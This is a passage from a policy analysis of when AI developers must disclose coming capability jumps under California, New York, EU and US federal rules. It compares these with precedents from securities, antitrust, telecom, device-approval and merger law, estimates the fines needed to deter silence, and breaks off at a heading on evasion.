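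Employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks can go to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their company poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or has broken the law. The company may not punish them for doing so. This protection would not cover an employee who revealed only that a much better model was about to launch.

The public still knows little about how well SB 53 works. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first annual summary of incidents until 2027. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say several basic questions remain unsettled a year after the law passed, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. They see the law mainly as a way to collect evidence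 for later policies, and say California needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

The fines are too small to matter much. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. The penalty section also applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that failed to publish its report would face no fine under it.

### New York's version

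New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act much closer to California's law and adopt the same $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. They also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

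New York could still make its law more demanding than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, gets broad powers to write and enforce rules. New York also gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

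### Europe's early notice

The European Commission can learn of a model much earlier. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so they often know this before training starts.

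Suppose a company plans to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a steady rate over 100 days. The model will pass the EU's threshold on day 5 and California's on day 50. Because the company knows from the start that the model will pass the EU's threshold, it has to notify the Commission by day 14, long before it can tell how good the finished model will be.

The Commission therefore learns from the notification that a large model is coming, but little about what it will be able to do. It may not learn of some capability jumps at all, because its 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same main training run as the same model. A company that greatly improved an existing model through later training might not have to send a new notification. This is a serious gap, because later training produced most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

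In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) similarly criticizes computing thresholds in general. They are easy to measure and companies can predict them, but more efficient training lets a company build an equally capable model with less computing power. De Mooy suggests using them only as a first filter, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities.

The Code of Practice covers some of what the notification leaves out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, a safety and security report by the time they put a model on the market. The report describes the model, its risks and the company's safety measures. The office may allow 15 more business days if the company is acting in good faith and has submitted an interim report.

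Signatories also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. This is the closest any current rule comes to requiring a forecast of a capability jump, although it covers only jumps to a higher risk tier.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and a fine of 3% of that alone would be about $1 billion, a thousand times California's maximum for one violation. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show how it does so.

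The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a company could argue that a model it uses only internally isn't on the market. The exemption's scope matters a great deal if companies begin to keep their best models to themselves.

### The federal government's 30 days

Executive Order 14409 directed federal agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would designate a model a "covered frontier model". It also directed them to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will get it early (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

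The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public launch. A draft from May allowed up to 90 days, but Trump abruptly decided not to sign it, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Some industry officials had wanted only 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

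The order promises to protect companies' confidential information and intellectual property, but companies still have reasons to hesitate. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warns that participants may face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models, and that a federal collection of sensitive details could attract hackers.

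### A framework that few people have read

The agencies finished the framework on 1 August 2026, and White House staff briefed selected companies on 4 August. These included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). Conner reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

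Most of what the public knows about Trump's AI framework comes from anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). They said the framework covers only closed models (those that others can't download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, even though developers can't take them back once people have downloaded them.

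Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for testing, because an early version may behave quite differently from the one customers get. But late submission is much less useful for advance notice, because the company may already have known about a capability jump for months.

The framework also limits employees' access to a model during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Axios' description doesn't make clear whether the limit applies to the developer's staff or only the government's. If it covers the developer's staff, a review could disrupt work at a company whose engineers already rely on the model every day, and the company would have a new reason to submit the model late or not at all.

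Secrecy also favours companies that were at the briefing. A developer that wasn't invited can't tell whether its next model is covered or what it would be agreeing to. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. The legal group Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on 7 August and later sued them, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). The government then released 132 pages of records with nearly everything of interest blacked out, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

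Some customers also benefit from early access. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations have approved early access and notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. A bank with access could postpone a big project because it has already tried the next model, while a competitor without it signs a contract for the current one.

### Is the federal review really voluntary?

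On paper, the model review is voluntary. The order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, and Lawfare, a legal publication, called the section on model review "conspicuously hands-off". Just Security, another legal publication, argues that the administration could not lawfully have made the review compulsory without authority from an existing law, which the order doesn't cite, or a new one from Congress.

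Events soon after the signing looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, taking them offline for 19 days. OpenAI then showed the government GPT-5.6 and its launch plans. Officials asked it to stagger the release and let them approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

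OpenAI agreed and began a limited release on 26 June. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that Altman called this "bad news" and that the company said such a process should not become the "long-term default". A few hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. On 8 July, Axios reported that OpenAI had the government's approval for a broad launch.

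The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes from these events that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes the administration, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that officials can decide who releases what without published standards or a clear way to appeal.

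These events happened before the framework existed, so they show what the administration was willing to do, not how the finished process works. Still, a developer would be unwise to ignore them, because it can lawfully refuse a review but refusing doesn't protect its launch from export controls. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, add that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner. A developer that gives notice may also face delays. OpenAI showed officials its model early and had to postpone its full launch by nearly two weeks.

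A federal review might also reduce what California learns. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a company agreed to secrecy in such a contract, it could argue that it no longer had to tell the state about the model under review.

### One model, month by month

A hypothetical large developer starts training a closed model on 1 October 2026, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations over 100 days. It gets strong test results on 11 January 2027, gives the model to its staff on 1 February and to selected partners on 1 April, and releases it on 3 May. The company sells in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

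The developer must notify the European Commission by 15 October that the model will exceed the computing threshold. Nobody yet knows how capable the model will be.

In January the company discovers that the model is far better than anything on sale. None of these rules requires it to disclose this to a government or the public. It has to follow its own safety framework, which may call for more tests or a review by senior staff, but all of that can happen inside the company.

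Staff start using the model in February. If the company assesses whether this use creates a catastrophic risk, it must send California a summary of the assessment. The summary is due at the end of March if the company reports by calendar quarter. If the company reports every six months instead, and California accepts that schedule as reasonable, the summary could arrive on 30 June, eight weeks after the public launch.

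The federal government can have access to the model from 2 March if the company chooses to take part. If the order had kept the draft's 90 days, counted the same way, access could have begun on 1 January, before the strong results came in. With the 14 days that some in the industry wanted, it would have begun on 18 March.

April is harder to judge, because California's law doesn't count sharing a model with outsiders as deployment if it is done mainly to develop or evaluate the model. If partners are only testing the model, the company can wait until May to publish its transparency report. If they are using it in their businesses, the report is due by 1 April, and customers can then learn from it that a new model exists. Some partners may do both, as when Harvey and Jane Street tried Astra on their own work. A company that wants to keep its model secret has good reason to call such access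 an evaluation. If any partners are in Europe, their access may also count as putting the model on the EU market, which would bring forward the deadline for the report to the AI Office.

By 3 May, the company must publish the reports that California and New York require. The AI Office should also have its report by that day, or about three weeks later if it grants the extension.

For the 79 days from 11 January to 31 March, none of these rules requires the company to tell any government its test results unless there is a serious incident. The public may have to wait 112 days, until the launch. During that time the company could sign customers to year-long contracts for the old model without breaking any of these rules. If the improvement is in something harmless, such as drafting contracts, the company does not have to report it to anyone, even in May.

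## How do other laws treat news of unreleased products?

AI laws let a developer keep most capability jumps secret until launch. The question of when a company must reveal its plans arose much earlier under laws on shares, competition and product approval, over mergers, cameras, telephone networks and medical devices. These laws mostly let a company keep its plans from customers, but some require it to tell investors, competitors or officials early.

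### What investors must hear

American law doesn't generally require a listed company to reveal its product plans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, has a list of events that companies must report within four business days, and finishing a better product isn't on it. Companies must describe work on new products in their prospectuses and annual reports if it is material to understanding the business, but they choose most of the detail. Stock exchange rules call for companies to release important news promptly, but allow some confidentiality.

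Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. That is hard to judge when the event may never happen. Basic, which made heat-resistant materials, denied three times that it was in merger talks before agreeing to a takeover in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold at lower prices in the meantime sued. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Basic, Inc., et al. v. Levinson, et al* (1988) that whether merger talks are material depends on how likely the deal is and how much it would matter to the company.

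The same test applies to an AI model. Suppose a successful launch would add $50 billion to a company worth $500 billion. Early in training, staff see a 10% chance of success, so the news is worth about $5 billion, or 1% of the company. After strong test results, the chance rises to 80% and the news is worth $40 billion, or 8%. The court set no percentage at which news becomes material, but investors would very likely care about 8%, which is more than companies lost on average in Hendricks and Singhal's study of missed launch dates.

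A company can keep even material news secret. Basic's legal trouble came from its denials, and it could have answered "no comment" instead. The court acknowledged that investors may take "no comment" as confirmation if a company denies false rumours and declines to comment only on true ones. An AI company has the same difficulty when customers ask about its next model.

A company can lawfully withhold news even when other people lose money as a result. In 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company, found a huge ore deposit in Ontario and kept quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. A federal appeals court later accepted that the company had a good business reason to delay announcing the find, but ruled against insiders who had bought the company's shares before the announcement. An AI company also profits from what others don't know when it signs customers to year-long contracts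 for a model it is about to replace.

A company takes more risk once it starts talking about the subject. Macquarie Infrastructure owned a fuel storage business. An investor, Moab Partners, sued because the company hadn't disclosed how much of the storage was for No. 6 fuel oil, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P*. New limits on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that oil. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P* (2024) that the anti-fraud rule Moab relied on covers half-truths but not pure omissions.

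Suppose a listed AI company expects its next model to reduce revenue for a quarter because customers will switch to it and pay less. Investors can't sue under that rule if the company says nothing about the coming quarter, but they may have a case if it boasts that customers are spending more than ever without mentioning the expected fall.

Patterson Belknap's *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab* points out that the SEC can still act when a company omits something the SEC's rules require, and that a company can be liable for omissions under Section 11 of the Securities Act. Section 11 covers the documents companies file to sell shares to the public, so it matters to Anthropic, which listed only in November 2026. SEC rules require those documents to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on sales. A company that expected a serious Osborne effect would have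 to consider disclosing it in a prospectus, which its customers can also read.

A capability jump is usually good news, though, and hiding good news mostly hurts people who sell their shares before it comes out. A company that issues new shares while hiding the news mainly hurts itself, because it sells them too cheaply. If a company buys back its shares, it profits from the sellers' ignorance, so it has to reveal the news first or wait.

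### Telling some investors but not others

The SEC's Regulation FD, adopted in 2000, limits private briefings by listed companies. If a company deliberately gives material news to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish the news at the same time. If the disclosure is accidental, the company must publish promptly. The rule makes an exception for recipients who expressly agree to keep the news confidential, and it doesn't normally cover news given to customers or government officials.

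Anthropic can therefore give a software company early access to a model without telling the stock market. It has to be more careful with trading firms, because they may be both customers and brokers. OpenAI let Jane Street try Astra before launch, but OpenAI wasn't listed, so Regulation FD didn't apply to it. Anthropic would now want a written promise of confidentiality from such a partner, and anyone there who traded on the news could face insider trading charges.

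The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation instead requires a company with shares listed there to publish inside information about itself as soon as possible. The company can delay if early publication would probably harm its legitimate interests, the delay doesn't contradict what it has already told the public, and it can keep the information secret. It must publish promptly once a rumour is accurate enough to show that the information is no longer secret.

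European regulators have accepted that a company may delay news of an invention to protect its intellectual property. It is less clear whether they would accept a delay meant to keep an old product selling. Since June 2026, companies no longer have to publish the intermediate steps of a long process, only its final outcome. Promising results from a half-trained model might well count as an intermediate step.

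If Anthropic had been listed in the EU when news of Claude Mythos leaked in March 2026, it would probably have had to publish the main facts quickly, whereas a company listed only in the United States could usually have declined to comment. Under either system, informing the whole market also means informing customers, since anyone can read a public announcement.

### Bets on launch dates

People who know when a model is coming out can make money without buying shares. On prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, they can buy contracts that pay out if a company releases a product by a certain date. In December 2025, several Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. It released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made more than $13,000 between them (Drew, *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions*).

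Earlier that autumn, people placed larger bets on the launch date of OpenAI's web browser. In the 40 hours before the launch, they opened 13 new accounts and bet a total of $309,486, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The figures come from the financial data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events involving OpenAI since March 2023, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*.

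These patterns are suspicious, but they don't prove that the bettors had inside information. A new account that bets heavily and wins may belong to a lucky outsider, and Unusual Whales chose what to flag partly by account age and bet size. OpenAI has confirmed that it fired one employee for breaking its ban on using confidential information on prediction markets, Semafor reported. OpenAI didn't identify the employee or the bets, so the bets may not have concerned a launch.

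Prosecutors have gone further in a case about Google's search statistics rather than a product. They accuse an information security engineer at the company of using inside knowledge to bet on what people were searching for, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, has also charged him. The bets covered at least 23 contracts and made about $1.2 million, according to Shome's *Google Employee’s Near-Perfect Polymarket Bets End in Insider Trading Charges* (2026).

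Company rules about share trading don't solve this problem. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that Anthropic's trading plan governs how employees trade its stock but doesn't cover bets on when a model will be released.

Such bets can also tip off customers. If a contract that pays $1 when a model launches this week jumps from 20 cents to 70, anyone watching can see that traders now think a launch is likely. A customer might then put off a purchase even though the company has announced nothing. Giving confidential notice to more officials and testers would also increase the number of people who could place such bets.

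### Kodak's secret camera

In March 1972 Kodak launched the Pocket Instamatic, a small camera that used a new size of film cartridge, the 110. Kodak sold almost three million that year, and no other company shipped a 110 camera until around Christmas. Berkey Photo, a much smaller camera maker, brought out its own in late 1973, and the first ones were faulty. Berkey argued that Kodak dominated cameras and film so completely that it should have given competitors enough warning to be ready on launch day. A jury awarded Berkey $15.25 million for lost camera sales, which antitrust law would have tripled.

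The Second Circuit's *Berkey Photo, Inc. v. Eastman Kodak Company* (1979) overturned that award. The appeals court held that Kodak had no duty to tell competing camera makers about the new system in advance, even if it had a monopoly. Companies take on the cost and risk of research because they hope to profit from being first, and the judges thought forced sharing would weaken this incentive.

They also doubted that anyone could write a workable rule. It would have to specify how much detail Kodak had to give its competitors and how far research must go before it is "ripe" for disclosure. A company that could learn the answers only from a jury years later might be more reluctant to innovate.

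Kodak decided case by case whether to disclose new products early. Before it launched Super-8 movie film in 1965, it gave other companies enough information to build cameras for it. Kodak had a fairly small share of the movie camera market, so it gained from having more cameras that could use its film. But it kept its first Instamatic secret in 1963, when it dominated the market for simple still cameras. The economics of early announcements would predict this pattern, since a company with few sales of its own has less to lose by announcing early.

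After a competitor, Bell & Howell, hinted at legal action, Kodak offered other camera makers advance details of the 110 for a fee. Berkey paid $10,000 for a general description and another $50,000 for eleven sheets of specifications and notes. This gave it slightly less than two months' warning, which was too little time to design a camera.

The court's two reasons don't apply equally to AI. Confidential notice to a regulator takes away little of the reward for being first unless it leaks, because the regulator doesn't build competing models. But deciding when research is ready to disclose is at least as hard for a model as for a camera, because test results arrive throughout training. The ruling interprets general antitrust law, so it doesn't prevent a legislature from specifically requiring notice.

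### Holding back a better flash

The Kodak case also produced internal evidence, which outsiders rarely see, that the company delayed better products to protect existing ones. The court described Kodak's marketing strategy as withholding improved cameras until it had got the maximum benefit from the previous model. Delaying a product goes further than keeping quiet about one that is almost ready, but critics attribute the same motive to AI companies.

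General Electric had developed a flash that worked with a small crystal in the camera, and needed a camera maker to use it. In early 1971 it indicated that it could reach full production in two years. Kodak urged delay, and suggested that General Electric keep up the appearance of progress, if only by deciding to "paint the red base black". The companies agreed not to tell other camera makers about the flash, and announced it in April 1975. The judges thought a jury could find that General Electric had kept a desirable product off the market for two years solely to suit Kodak.

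The appeals court upheld the finding that Kodak had broken antitrust law through its agreements with flash makers, but ordered a new trial on most of the damages. It reasoned that the law treats an agreement between companies more strictly than one company's decision to keep a secret. The ruling still allows some joint projects and secrecy clauses, but a court has to look at the companies' size, what each contributed and whether the secrecy went further than the project needed.

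When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case, a dissenting opinion objected to this part of the ruling, calling the idea that competition law could make a company warn a competitor about a new product "difficult to fathom". Kodak had spent millions of dollars on the joint projects, which the dissent assumed couldn't have succeeded without that money.

An AI developer that decides alone to withhold a model is in much the same position as Kodak with the 110 camera. Two developers that agree to withhold their models, or one that makes a chip supplier hide an advance from everyone else, would be closer to the flash agreements. Safety might be a much better justification than Kodak had, but the companies would need evidence that it was their real reason.

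### When a telephone company must speak

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of network changes* requires established local telephone companies to give public notice of changes that will affect a competitor's service or the connection between the two companies' networks. The rule exists because a new competitor's calls may have to travel over the established company's network, and an unexpected change could cut off the competitor's customers.

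The rule ties the duty to a business decision, which avoids the question of when research is ripe. The duty begins at the "make/buy point", when the company decides to make or buy a product whose design affects or relies on a new or changed network interface. If the change needs no such product, the duty begins with a "definite decision". The Code of Federal Regulations defines this as the point when the company has decided the change is warranted, set a timetable and taken any step to carry it out.

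The minimum notice depends on how quickly the company can act. Suppose it decides on 1 March 2027 to buy new equipment.

- If installation will take 18 months, it must give notice in March 2027, well over the required minimum of 12 months before the change.
- If it can finish in nine months, it must still give notice in March, and the minimum falls to six months.
- If it can finish in four months, it can use a faster procedure for short-term changes.

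The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which wrote these rules, decided in March 2026 to stop requiring companies to file the notices with it. It had processed more than 400 in two years without receiving any opposing comments. But it kept the duty to notify the public, because surprise changes could disrupt service and emergency calls. Under the new version in the Federal Register (2026), companies can post notices on their own websites but can't put them behind a paywall. For short-term changes, they must also tell directly connected telephone companies at least ten days ahead.

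Customers can read these notices too, but few people would postpone getting a telephone because of a new network interface. News that a much stronger AI model is coming is far more likely to make customers delay buying. The closest AI equivalent to a network notice would be a warning to software developers that a company is about to withdraw a model or change how their programs connect to it.

The long notice periods wouldn't suit AI either. By Tunguz's count, the best models have improved noticeably about every three and a half months, so a developer giving 12 months' notice would have to describe a model about three improvements ahead. A rule triggered by the decision to release a product also gives a company some control over when it must give notice. An AI company could train and test a model, use it internally for months and still truthfully say it hadn't decided to release it.

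### Why Apple showed the iPhone early

Steve Jobs unveiled the first iPhone on 9 January 2007, almost six months before it went on sale. Companies need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell a phone in the United States, because its radio signals can interfere with other equipment. Jobs told the audience that getting this approval would take a few months, and that Apple would rather introduce the phone itself than leave that to the FCC.

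The FCC doesn't normally make an application public before it approves the equipment. Once it does, anyone can find the approval in its online database. The applicant can ask the FCC to withhold photographs and user manuals for up to 180 days, and to keep circuit diagrams secret for longer. But the approval itself would still have shown that Apple had a phone.

Jobs was therefore right that the FCC could spoil the surprise, but this doesn't fully explain why he spoke in January. The FCC approved the phone in May, so Apple could have kept its application confidential for another four months. Apple may have feared leaks from test laboratories or the phone network. It also had no earlier phone whose sales the announcement could hurt, so most people who waited for an iPhone would otherwise have bought from Nokia, Motorola or another competitor. Later iPhones, which replaced phones Apple was selling,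 have usually gone on sale within a few weeks of their announcement, even though they needed the same approval.

In 2025 the FCC mistakenly published circuit diagrams of the iPhone 16e that Apple had asked it to keep secret. The phone had already been on sale for months, so the diagrams were more useful to competitors than to anyone deciding whether to wait for it.

An FCC application also reveals less than an AI regulator would need. The FCC has to know how strong a phone's signals are, but not whether the phone is much better than last year's. A notice about a capability jump is of little use unless it describes the improvement, and that description would interest customers and rivals if it leaked.

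### Notice that stays confidential

Makers of many medical devices must notify the FDA at least 90 days before they intend to start selling one, and can't sell it until the agency clears it. If a company has kept secret that it plans to sell the device, it can ask the FDA to conceal even the existence of the notification for 90 days. The agency gives makers of new drugs similar protection.

To qualify for this secrecy, the device maker must certify that, as far as it knows, nobody has revealed its plan to outsiders other than paid consultants and law or advertising firms that have promised confidentiality. It must also tell the FDA if it later reveals the plan itself. Under a similar rule for AI, a company would have to choose between early customers and official secrecy. OpenAI, for example, probably couldn't have asked a regulator to conceal Astra after letting Harvey and Jane Street try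 it.

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, which keep the filings confidential. The companies must then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. If officials ask for more documents, the wait normally lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. Companies that go ahead too soon risk fines of more than $50,000 a day.

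The act exempts these filings from public records requests and forbids officials to publish them except as needed in legal proceedings. Companies can file after signing a preliminary agreement, before they announce anything. They can also ask officials to end the wait early, but they may give up some secrecy by doing so, because the agencies must publish the fact that they agreed.

Merger review is the best precedent for telling officials a commercial secret without telling customers, but a merger is easier to keep secret than a model. A small group of executives, lawyers and bankers can negotiate a deal, whereas many employees, along with outside testers and partners, may use a new model every day before its release. Private briefings for officials can also leak, as Altman's demonstration of Astra in Washington did.

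## What kind of advance notice could work despite these incentives?

An AI company could tell officials about a coming capability jump without telling its customers, much as merging companies do. Several people have proposed notice rules since 2024, and their proposals differ on when a company must give notice, who receives it and whether the company then has to wait. These choices largely determine how much a company would gain by getting around the rule.

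### The main proposals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, made the simplest proposal in Time magazine in October 2024. They wanted a company to tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. A month earlier, the U.S. Commerce Department had proposed requiring developers to report to the government on their frontier models and their tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Insurance Journal (2024). That proposal never became a rule.

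Charnock and colleagues focus on models that companies use internally. They suggest that companies report scores on a few tests of AI research skill at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Companies would also report whether the model is far ahead of their public ones in areas such as hacking, how long it works without human direction, and roughly how many employees can use it. Auditors and regulators would get some sensitive details, such as how the model is related to those on sale, shortly before the public does. Details that could speed up a race might stay private.

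In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes rules that borrow from those for listed companies. Developers would have to file confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their own research, and also file within four business days of discovering a material change. In October the group put forward a framework for making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

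*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposes laws that would require outside testing, put evaluators inside AI companies, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

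| Proposal | Trigger | Who learns | Content | Timing | Standstill on release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Ball | First sight of a major capability | The public | The new capability | When the company observes it | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Major internal update, or 90 days | Regulators and auditors first for sensitive details | Test scores, uses, safeguards and oversight | Regular, whatever the release date | No |
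| Americans for Responsible Innovation (August) | End of a quarter, or a material change in automated research | The government, with some public summaries | How much research AI does and how people check it | Four business days after discovering a change | Only by emergency order |
| Amodei | A much stronger model | Outside testers and evaluators | Risk assessments and tests | 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next model | No, the wait applies to research use |

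The hypothetical developer gets strong test results on 11 January 2027, gives the model to staff on 1 February and launches it on 3 May. Under Kokotajlo and Ball's rule, the public would hear in January. Under the August blueprint, the government would hear by 5 February if the company noticed on 1 February that the model had materially changed its research. Under Amodei's plan, if the waiting period started with the test results, researchers couldn't use the model to build its successor until 12 March or 11 April, but the company could still launch the model on 3 May.

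A House bill from June 2026 would make developers report dangerous capabilities to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, describes a Senate measure that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce. The White House and some leading developers have released a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a step towards self-regulation that leaves other questions open.

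### What a month of public notice might cost

Suppose a company takes in $4 billion a month, about as much as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose also that 10% of that, or $400 million, comes from new integrations, where customers build the model into their systems for the first time. Existing users have little reason to stop using the model, so only this $400 million is at risk.

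If public notice leads 30% of these customers to wait, a month of notice defers $120 million in sales. If a quarter of the deferred business goes to rivals, the company permanently loses $30 million. With three months of notice, $360 million is deferred and the company loses $90 million.

These percentages are illustrative. The three-month figures are probably too high for the same customers, because fewer people will wait three months for a model than will wait one month. But the calculation also treats each integration as a fixed job that the customer can do later. If customers would have used the model every day, the company loses the full $120 million in fees for the missing month, even if nobody goes to a rival. If the customers who leave would have kept spending $30 million a month for a year, losing them costs $360 million.

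The loss could also be much smaller. A company short of computing power could serve other customers in the meantime, and early news might persuade some customers not to leave. If the news saved $30 million of business, or 0.75% of the company's monthly revenue, that would cancel out the loss in the original example.

News of a delay could even help current sales. When Anthropic said it had put off training its next model, customers learned they would probably wait longer for it, which gave them more reason to use the current one. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading doesn't show what investors thought of the delay itself.

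### How large would a fine have to be?

A company that cares only about money will stay silent if the sales it saves are worth more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If regulators catch one silent company in five, the fine must exceed $150 million to deter a company that would lose $30 million in sales by giving notice.

| Change to the example | Sales lost to notice | Fine needed if caught one time in five | Fine needed if caught one time in two |
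|---|---|---|---|
| None (one month of notice) | $30 million | $150 million | $60 million |
| Three months of notice | $90 million | $450 million | $180 million |
| Only 10% of new customers wait | $10 million | $50 million | $20 million |
| Half the deferred sales go to rivals | $60 million | $300 million | $120 million |
| No deferred sales come back | $120 million | $600 million | $240 million |

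At the same one-in-five chance of being caught, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would offset a loss of only $200,000, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation would offset $600,000. The European Union's maximum of 3% of annual turnover would be $1.44 billion for this company, which would offset a $30 million loss even if regulators caught only one case in 48. But none of these laws requires public notice of a capability jump, and regulators may impose much less than the maximum.

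A daily fine would work better than a fixed one, because the company saves more sales the longer it stays silent. In the example, a fine of $5 million a day would equal the company's gain whether it stayed silent for one month or three.

Regulators could also try to catch more of the companies that fail to give notice. Once a company launches a model, an inspector with access to its records could find out when its staff first saw strong test results. A model that is never released is much harder to detect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes independent audits and whistleblower protection, both of which could help.

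Very large fines could lead companies to send customers and officials many warnings about ordinary updates, because it is often unclear whether an improvement counts as a jump. With a fine of $1.5 billion and a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the company in the example would do better to give notice whenever it saw more than a 10% chance that regulators would call the improvement a jump.

### Adding a standstill

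Notice alone costs a company some sales of its current model, and a standstill can also cost it earnings from the new one. Suppose the new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month. If a standstill delays its launch by a month and the notice is public, the company loses $530 million, including $30 million in sales of the current model. If the company has a one-in-five chance of getting caught, the fine for ignoring the rule would have to exceed $2.65 billion to deter it.

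A standstill may delay a launch by much less than its full length, because companies need time for testing anyway. OpenAI launched Astra 28 days after its first finding about the model's hacking ability. A 30-day standstill starting from that finding would have delayed the launch by two days, and a 90-day one by 62 days. At $500 million a month, those delays would have cost about $33 million and just over $1 billion, respectively.

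But a standstill makes evasion easier to detect. If a company can't release a model until 30 days after it files a notice, anyone with access to the filing records can check whether it filed in time. A company that planned ahead could file confidentially during its normal testing and lose almost nothing. Companies would also have a reason to file early, since the 30 days wouldn't start until they did.

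Amodei's waiting period has the opposite strengths. The company could keep selling the new model during the wait, so it would lose little immediate revenue. But outsiders can't easily see whether its researchers are using the model, so enforcement would depend on evaluators inside the company or access to its computer logs. A company that waits alone also risks falling behind, which may help explain why Anthropic's own wait is so much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called even the six-week training delay "very substantial".

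### How companies could get around the rules

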